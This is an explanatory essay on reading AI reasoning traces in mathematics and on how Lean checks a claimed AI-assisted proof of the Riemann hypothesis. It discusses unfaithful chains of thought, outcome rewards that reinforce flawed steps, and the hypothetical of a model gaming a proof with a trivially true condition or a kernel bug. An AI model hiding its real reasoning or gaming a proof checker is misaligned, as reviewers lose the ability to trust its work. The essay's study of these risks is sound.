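# Reading the reasoning traces of AI mathematics to find errors, human bias and overlooked patterns

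## What a reasoning trace is and what an audit of it could show

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model generates between receiving a question and giving its answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to tens of thousands of words and include test calculations, abandoned approaches and second attempts at the same step. The answer is usually much shorter.

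Traces matter to mathematicians because language models now settle open research problems. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and found it valid. They could also read the trace, looking for errors not visible in the finished proof, signs that conventional opinion had steered the search, or mathematics that people had overlooked. Whether such an audit is worth doing depends on what a trace is, which depends on how models come to produce one.

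### How a model learns to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output. Writing out a partial result can help the model because that result becomes part of the input for everything that follows. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write intermediate steps without being asked.

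*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described one way of training reasoning models. For an early version, R1-Zero, the researchers instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model generated 16 outputs for each question, and a program rewarded each output only for a correct final answer and proper use of the markers. The training algorithm then scored each output by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and made outputs with high scores more likely.

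Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs end in the right answer and all 16 use the markers properly. Each correct output then scores about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Because the score applies to the whole output, training makes a false step in a correct output more likely, along with everything else in it. Training also makes a careful trace less likely if a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong.

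DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand examples written in a conversational, human-like style, which is partly why R1's traces resemble a person thinking aloud. It then added a reward for keeping to one language and a safety reward that took the trace into account. So developers do sometimes grade traces, but these grades concern language and harmful content, not whether a step is valid or had anything to do with the answer.

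Proofs need a different reward because they have no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to grade written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grade as the reward. They wanted to avoid answer-only training because a model can reach a right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". Their reward covers the proof and the model's own written critique of it, but not any text that comes before the proof.

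Traces may still reflect how the model got its answer, but nobody should assume that they do. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's original reasoning model, told Quanta that reinforcement learning (the general name for this kind of training by reward) probably does not encourage such traces. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small models in which the answer came to depend less on the trace in 19 of 40 tasks.

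### Five things people call "the model's reasoning"

The phrase "the model's reasoning" can refer to any of five objects, and claims about one often fail for another.

- The network's computation is the arithmetic that turns the text so far into the next token. It consists of numbers, and nobody can simply read it.
- The raw trace is the text that the model emits before its answer.
- The released trace is the version that outsiders can read, which the developer may have shortened, summarised or rewritten.
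- The final proof is the argument that the model gives as its answer.
- The formal proof, where one exists, is a version in a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step.

For the Erdős result, OpenAI published the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians and what it called an abridged version of the chain of thought. Quanta describes the abridged version as a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen the original output. The proof was edited too. According to a footnote in the companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one go and people then improved the exposition with Codex. A mathematician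 who reads the released trace is therefore reading an edited account of a text that may or may not reflect the model's computation.

An informal proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical language, is also further from a formal proof than it looks. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that even very rigorous informal proofs leave out large amounts of logical detail. Whoever formalises such a proof has to reconstruct the missing steps and choose among several ways of stating the same idea. Readers of an informal proof have to do that work in their heads.

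### Faithful, legible and correct

A trace is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation more precisely as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. It can leave out individual operations in the network as long as the simplification is accurate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through the trace rather than bypassing it.

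A trace is legible if a suitably trained person can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that legibility does not measure quality, so a trace can be legible even if its reasoning is confused or wrong. Mathematical correctness is a separate property that concerns only whether the steps are valid.

Any one of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. For example, suppose a model is asked to simplify 16/64 and cancels the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2. If the model did get its answer by cancelling digits, a trace that shows this step is both faithful and legible, even though the mathematics is wrong. A program that compares only the final answer with a key would mark it correct.

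Barez and colleagues illustrate a failure of faithfulness with a right triangle whose legs are 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the question also contains a planted line giving the perimeter as 32 cm, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning that line. The trace is then both wrong and unfaithful. If the planted figure is 30 instead, the model may copy it while setting out the usual calculation with Pythagoras' theorem. Every step is then correct and easy to read, but the answer didn't come from those steps, and a reader couldn't tell this from the trace.

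A trace can be illegible even when its reasoning is sound and really did produce the answer. This happens when it is written in a mixture of languages or a private shorthand that the reader cannot decode. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was a mild case.

Researchers differ on whether sound reasoning is part of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues list it among their criteria for a faithful explanation, but grant that it cannot be a strict requirement because a model may itself reason badly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates soundness from faithfulness, so a trace with errors still counts as faithful if the errors were part of how the model reached its answer. Separating them is more useful for an audit, because an accurate record of a mistake is one of the things an auditor most wants to find.

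A reasoning trace can read well without showing which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model working on a competition geometry problem. At two points the trace contains nearly identical remarks suggesting that there may be an error in the setup. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each remark and counted how often it reached its original answer. One remark made no difference, while the other, which led to a sign error in the coordinates of a point, raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%. A person reading the two remarks side by side could not have told which one mattered. Tests like this measure a step's causal importance, which is how much the answer changes when the step is removed, altered or regenerated.

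### The case for checking only the proof

A mathematician might therefore reasonably choose not to read the trace. This approach, oracle treatment, means accepting or rejecting a model's result by checking its proof, without asking how the model found it. The philosopher Yehuda Rav once imagined an oracle that could decide whether mathematical propositions were true. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) observes that current AI systems already do more than that, since they propose lemmas and construct large parts of proofs. This helps the case for oracle treatment, because people can check a proof, while they would have had to trust the answers of Rav's oracle.

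The central argument is that the validity of a proof does not depend on its history. Even if a model found a proof through irrelevant word associations, the theorem is true if each line follows from earlier lines and known results. Philosophers call this the distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, terms Reichenbach introduced in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and skips whole groups of steps that a complete exposition would need. He concluded that one can never fairly object to a logical reconstruction on the grounds that the actual thinking went differently. By the same reasoning, a messy trace does not count against a valid proof.

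According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it became widely accepted in the 19th century, before the view had a name. The entry also notes that Reichenbach's own position was more complicated, because he thought philosophy should describe and reconstruct scientists' thinking as well as evaluate it. The view is about as strong in mathematics as it could be in any field, because a complete proof establishes that a theorem is true regardless of how anyone found it.

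Some AI researchers take much the same view on practical grounds. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which biologists use although nobody knows what associations it relies on. She also said that people want the right answer for the right reason, so they can trust the system. That concern matters little for a theorem whose proof has passed a thorough check, but more for the same model's next result, which nobody has checked yet.

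Some objections to treating an AI system as an oracle have nothing to do with validity. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable, since mathematicians also want proofs of interesting statements and proofs that help them understand. This seems right, but it is not by itself a reason to read traces, because the understanding might come from studying the finished proof.

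### Where a trace could still matter

The argument from justification assumes that the proof is complete, but informal proofs leave gaps for the reader to fill. Readers decide how closely to examine each gap partly on the basis of what they know about the author. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers why origin should matter if two papers are identical but one was written without any AI and the other was entirely AI-generated. Part of the answer it gives is that readers used to presume that an author had engaged with the argument, and an AI-generated paper undermines that presumption. Although the two papers are equally valid or invalid, a referee who would have accepted a routine-looking step in the first without checking it may have less reason to do so in the second. A model's own assessment of its proof is a poor substitute for that presumption. Shao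 and colleagues report that models trained only on final answers often label proofs valid when they contain obvious logical flaws.

A trace might help a referee find claims that were tested but not proved. Suppose a long proof states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0 and comments that this is easy to verify. In the trace, the model computes the value for each n from 0 to 39, gets a prime every time, and then states the general rule. All forty calculations are correct, but the rule fails at n = 40, where the expression equals 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². A careful referee would query the claim anyway, since it comes without an argument, but the trace shows that it rests only on forty tested cases. In a proof with dozens of steps labelled easy, that could help the referee decide which to check first. A formal proof would make this use of the trace unnecessary, because the proof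 checker would reject the claim.

The other use for a trace is to study how the model searched for a proof. A proof contains the approach that worked, but it does not normally show which approaches the model tried and dropped, or what it assumed at the start about whether the statement was true. Anyone studying human bias in mathematics needs that information.

Human bias here means a belief or habit of mathematicians that influences which claims and methods are seriously tried. For example, Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points at distance exactly 1, among n points in the plane, could grow only slightly faster than n. Timothy Gowers writes in the companion paper that he had thought a little about the problem but "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". Daniel Litt, another contributor, suggests that specialists may have anchored on a mistaken belief about the answer.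 A problem's reputation for difficulty may also lead experts and students to spend less time on it, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

A model can also inherit such habits from the human writing in its training data. The same article reports that models often try to avoid attempting an open problem by pointing to humans' failed attempts. An OpenAI model found a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about covering networks with loops, after OpenAI instructed it in the prompt not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up.

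That proof is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried, which makes it a good candidate for an overlooked pattern, meaning a true structure or workable method that people could have found with known tools but did not. A result that needed an entirely new theory, or more computation than people could have managed, would not qualify. It is hard to judge what people could have found, because almost any proof looks more accessible once it has been explained. Gowers suggests a rough measure, the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the Erdős problem, his first hint is to look for a counterexample. In principle that is one bit of information, a choice between two options. Gowers argues that it was worth more in practice, because most experts believed the conjecture and would have had to change their minds, so on this measure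 a shared bias can make even a short proof hard to find.

Even an unfaithful trace may help an auditor find errors, because the auditor can go back to the proof and check whether a suspicious step holds. A claim about why the search went the way it did can't be checked this way. If the trace omits the real reason for a choice, or an editor has cut the passage where the model made that choice, the finished proof will not reveal the omission. Gowers raises the first of these possibilities. He saw no obvious sign of inefficient searching in the chain of thought, but allowed that a lot of additional "actual thought" might lie behind each step.

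## What a machine-checked proof establishes without its reasoning

The case for judging a model's result by its proof alone is strongest when the proof is formal, because a formal proof leaves no gaps for a referee to fill.

The most striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, ζ(s). For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the function extends in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

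On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million uncommented lines, and a four-page note that describes the mathematics in fragments. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but chose not to publish it. The next day, in the joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. At that point, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

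### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given such a function f and a proof p of P, the expression f p is a proof of Q. To check it, a program only has to confirm that f takes a proof of P and that p is one, whatever P and Q are about.

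People and models rarely write these objects by hand. They write short commands, which Lean's front end expands into a complete object called the proof term. The front end is large and may contain mistakes, so Lean does not rely on it. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks the finished term against a fixed set of rules.

Every proof also starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians group related objects and treat them as equal. The axiom of choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies an element of any type that has at least one. Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, uses all three throughout.

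If a correctly working kernel accepts a term as a proof of a statement, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how the term was found. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this from whether the statement is the one people intended, which Lean can't settle.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to such claims, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and readers disagreed about how much the code proved. Buzzard proposed four questions:

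- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

A Lean statement can compile without meaning what its author intended. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

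Trying to prove the statement exposes a mistake like this one, because a false statement has no valid proof. Buzzard applies the same reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of it, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the statement would have been false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it makes the theorem too easy.

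Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A correct proof can also solve a problem similar to a famous one without solving the famous one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* gives a possible example, since it is an open question whether a fluid that blows up under an applied force meets the Clay Institute's formulation of the problem.

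The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its formal statement already existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had written it for Mathlib, and specialists had examined it before there was any proof to fit it to. It has five parts:

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
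| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The third part excludes the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, and therefore unprovable, since ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part 1/2.

Changing one symbol would do more harm. Suppose the clause had ℂ in place of ℕ, so that n could be any complex number. Every s would then have the form −2(n + 1), with n = −s/2 − 1. A zero at 0.7 + 100i, for instance, would refute the Riemann hypothesis, but under the altered clause it would count as a trivial zero with n = −1.35 − 50i. No number could meet all the conditions, so the theorem would hold automatically and have a proof a few lines long. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, because it would be valid, but the statement it proved would be worthless. Only someone who reads the clause and knows its purpose would notice the mistake.

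Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount the history of the clause s ≠ 1 in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 gives ζ(1) a value by accident. Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the accidental value happened to be 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1 and the statement would be trivially false. It took a calculation to show that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, and that the clause therefore makes no logical difference.

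A reader must also trust that the library's `riemannZeta` correctly defines ζ. Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that their function has the properties mathematicians expect, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and the equation relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). A wrong definition would be unlikely to have all these properties.

Alpöge's release contains four more theorems, whose statements are not in Mathlib. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through their wording symbol by symbol. Two of the theorems cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Writing "at least 0" instead would include zeros with real part exactly 0 and make both statements false. In total, a person has to read about twenty lines, while the machine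 checks 17 million.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling means running Lean on every source file, so that the front end builds the proof terms and the kernel checks them. Very large proofs are hard to compile in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

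In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled all 175,187 Riemann files without an error in just over 52 hours on a 20-core machine. According to the joint statement, dozens of people reported a successful build within a day and produced the same exported proof.

A successful build doesn't guarantee a complete proof. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and a theorem can look complete in the editor even if it depends on an earlier one with such a gap. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean turns each `sorry` into an extra axiom, so a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes the gap. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this command on the five main theorems and found only the three standard axioms. Schiller also searched every source file for `sorry`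 and for commands that can bypass the kernel, read the matches and found nothing that added an unchecked theorem.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Reading the statement and compiling the code are not enough to settle this question, because Lean lets users extend the language itself. A file could, in principle, change how Lean interprets later text, so that a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis means something else. Code can also run arbitrary commands on the computer that compiles it. For these reasons, the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

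The defence is to keep the statement separate from the proof. Members of the Lean community wrote the statement, without a proof, in its own file that imports only Mathlib. They then exported Alpöge's proof as plain data, which can't run commands, and compared the theorem it proves with the one in the trusted file. Two independent tools confirmed the match. One of them, `comparator`, also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

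The comparison would mean little if someone had tampered with Mathlib's definitions. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) therefore compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind his build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

All of this depends on the kernel, a program that can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had omitted a check on one kind of type definition, so a badly formed expression could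 pass and produce a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof again with a kernel written by someone else. Kumar's disproof had also passed one of these, nanoda, but only because he used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the practice. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

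De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens that objection. An OpenAI system for finding security flaws had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. This shows that the two programs tend to fail in different places, although mistakes found by a deliberate search don't show how often a second checker would protect mathematicians from an accidental error.

Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is itself contradictory. This still requires trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, and the compiler, since a bug there could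 corrupt the running program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

Alpöge's proof passed all of these checkers. Rubinstein replayed every module (one file's worth of code) through Lean's own kernel, which accepted all 175,187. He then ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 declarations (single definitions, theorems or axioms) behind the five theorems, and it reported no errors. Sutherland's run of con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. The joint statement lists con-ron and several third-party checkers among those that accepted the exported proof. An older version of con-leche had declined the file because it did not support one of the types in it, which Sutherland distinguishes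 from a rejection. The newer version accepted the proof.

There is also little sign that models cheat in this way on their own. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Meaningless steps in a valid proof

Soon after the release, a critic named Nielsen examined the proof and found that a condition used on the way to the main theorem was defined as `True`. The condition should have expressed something about geometry, but under this definition anything satisfied it. Nielsen concluded that the files proved only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

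Schiller tested this by listing the roughly 1.48 million items that the compiled proof mentions, directly or indirectly. Nielsen was right that the proof uses the empty version of the condition and never uses a more substantial one that also appears in the code, but the conclusion does not follow. If someone bundles a proof of `True` with a proof that 5 = 2 + 3, then takes out the second proof and presents it as a theorem, the theorem is still valid even though the first proof is worthless. Schiller found that Alpöge's proof creates the empty certificate once and then passes it along, and he found no place where the proof unpacks it to extract information.

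The same would apply to anything embarrassing in the trace. If Claude's trace showed it failing to establish the real geometric condition and writing `True` to get past the obstacle, a reader would have good reason to suspect a cheat. In an informal proof, following up that suspicion might reveal a real gap. Here, several kernels have accepted the term as a proof of Mathlib's statement, so the theorem would stand, though the reader would have learned something about how Claude works.

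### What is left for a trace to answer

Once a mathematician trusts the statement and the checkers, a trace cannot add evidence that the theorem is true. Any error in the trace is either absent from the final proof or in a part that does not affect the proof's validity.

A trace could still help a reader decide whether to trust the statement or the checkers. It might contain a remark that a hypothesis can never hold, or show the model looking for a weakness in the kernel. Either would be a useful warning, but someone would still have to read the statement or run another checker. The absence of such a passage would prove little, because traces can leave things out. For the Riemann hypothesis, reading twenty lines is easier and more reliable than searching a trace. A trace may be more useful for Axiom's classification theorem, where signs that the model had trouble with a particular definition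 could help a reader choose which of the 5,600 lines to examine first.

Many AI-generated results have no machine-checked proof. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. Readers of the papers without Lean code still have to look for gaps in informal proofs, and a reasoning trace might help them.

Even a perfect certificate leaves out most of what mathematicians want to know, including which ideas make the proof work and how much of the code is necessary. A rewrite by Anthropic staff and Claude five days later needed only about 76,000 lines. Schiller's list of 1.48 million items shows what the proof mentions rather than what it requires, and Schiller does not claim to have identified the mathematical mechanism.

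The certificate also doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. According to Maier, Alpöge traces the argument in a note to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one group to another. The Lean files can't show whether Alpöge hinted at that idea, what Claude tried before it, or whether specialists had the tools to find it earlier but some reason not to look.

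## What readers recover from finished proofs and programs

Alpöge's Lean files contain the whole argument, though they may leave out details of the search, and mathematicians began reading it within hours of its release. How much they understood from it is a useful baseline for judging traces, because a trace is worth reading only for what readers can't learn from the finished proof.

The files are hard to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the more than 175,000 files has any comments.

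### Mapping the Riemann proof

The day after the release, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof, and a day later he extended it to 265 pages. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, covered only the zeta function, and tried to put the argument into the language of classical number theory. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a "main inequality", an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and from two further estimates that he proves using published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright, so for now the guide is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis conditional on all thirteen.

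Bartosz Naskręcki produced an illustrated map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components and ties 107 Lean declarations to them. The outline is easier to follow than the length of the code would suggest. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The map's central example is the quantity

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

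where the sum runs over n up to y and γ is Euler's constant. The sum collects information about primes, and the other terms subtract its expected value. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the constant log 2π. A zero of ζ with real part 0.7 would instead make G swing up and down by amounts that grow like y^0.7.

The proof has three steps:

1. For any small ε, results from number theory show that certain positive combinations of sums like G are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y.
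2. Suppose ζ had a zero with real part 0.7. Taking ε = 0.02 makes the bound x^0.68, and an argument from analysis shows that such a zero is incompatible with it. The same works for any real part above 1/2, with a suitable ε.
3. Nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods, and Naskręcki's project confirmed in Lean that they work if one assumes the bound in step 1. The difficulty is in step 1, which appears to play the same role as Rubinstein's main inequality. Within two days, readers had the outline of the proof and knew where the hard part was, but they could not explain why the bound in step 1 was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

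These readers had Alpöge's four-page note as well as the code, and the note mentions Stepanov's method and the theta lifts. It is hard to know how long they would have needed to find those two ideas in the 17 million lines without it.

Automatic surveys of the code are coarser. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five, which fits the idea that models connect areas that specialists rarely combine. But Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted each file by its name and the names of the results in it. The Riemann files also include a lot of background theory that Mathlib lacks, which may make the proof look broader than one that can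 import what it needs. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map, uses a classifier to assign files to fields, and its assignments match a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time.

### Shortening it

Shortening a proof can show which parts of it mattered. According to Jay, volunteers in the rh-trim project found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had written in Lean. The volunteers then tried to delete everything the main theorems did not use. This would have shortened the code by at most about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

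The rewrite that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November went much further. They released both the compact edition, of about 76,000 lines, and a readable one of about 300,000, with explanations and a guide to the files. The compact edition has the same theorem statements as the original and passed the same kinds of checks. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server.

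The gap between 8% and more than 99% shows that the original code was long because the proof took detours, not because Claude had left abandoned attempts in it. Most of the code was in use, and deleting unused code cannot remove a detour that the proof takes. Alpöge had warned in his note that he might have built strange choices into the argument. Anyone who had studied the original line by line would have spent most of their time on material that the theorem doesn't need.

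The new line count does not convert reliably into pages, because the compact edition packs more mathematics into each line. Jay estimates fewer than 1,300 pages, by scaling down from the 250,000 that Alpöge first gave as the length of his prose version. However, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected that most of the material was unnecessary. The same scaling from 60,000 pages would give about 310.

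*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) offers a theory of why shortening should help. Letovsky suggests that a hard proof may have equivalent versions that are easier to follow, and he proposes size, measured relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, as one criterion for finding them. For example, repeated passages can become a single lemma, and familiar concepts can come from the library without adding to the proof's size. Sernau's two editions suggest that shortening helps only up to a point. Both are far shorter than the original, but the edition meant for human readers is about four times as long as the other.

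The rewrite is also an imperfect test of what people can learn from a finished proof, because Sernau's team works for the same company as Alpöge and may have been able to ask him questions or look at records of the search. Rubinstein's guide is a better test because it was written from outside the company, though it has not got as far.

### What the code leaves out about the search

Alpöge's note contains one detail about the search that no reader could have got from the Lean files. It concerns the repeated vanishing in Stepanov's method, which limits how many points a curve can have. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish 10 times at each of at most 100 points. For a curve over a field with q elements, mathematicians choose m to be about √q,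 which gives an error in the count of about √q, as the Riemann hypothesis for curves requires.

Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers, where each theta lift could imitate one extra order of vanishing. Claude then suggested chaining together about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or roughly a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, although he also thought that, in hindsight, the number could hardly have been anything else. The count matches the √q in Stepanov's argument.

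The finished proof contains the chain, and Naskręcki's map lists it among the tools for step 1. Readers depend on Alpöge's brief testimony to find out who suggested what. He wrote a longer account of the search but cut it to a timeline on a colleague's advice. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that his descriptions of the parts he understood least paraphrase an AI-written summary and may make no sense.

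Some readers have tried to match the timeline to the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* highlights the files where each step seems to appear and grades the evidence from clear to weak. A good match can show that an idea ended up in the proof, but not who had it first or why. An unedited trace would be better evidence of the order of events, even if it left out some of the reasons.

### Proofs at different stages of digestion

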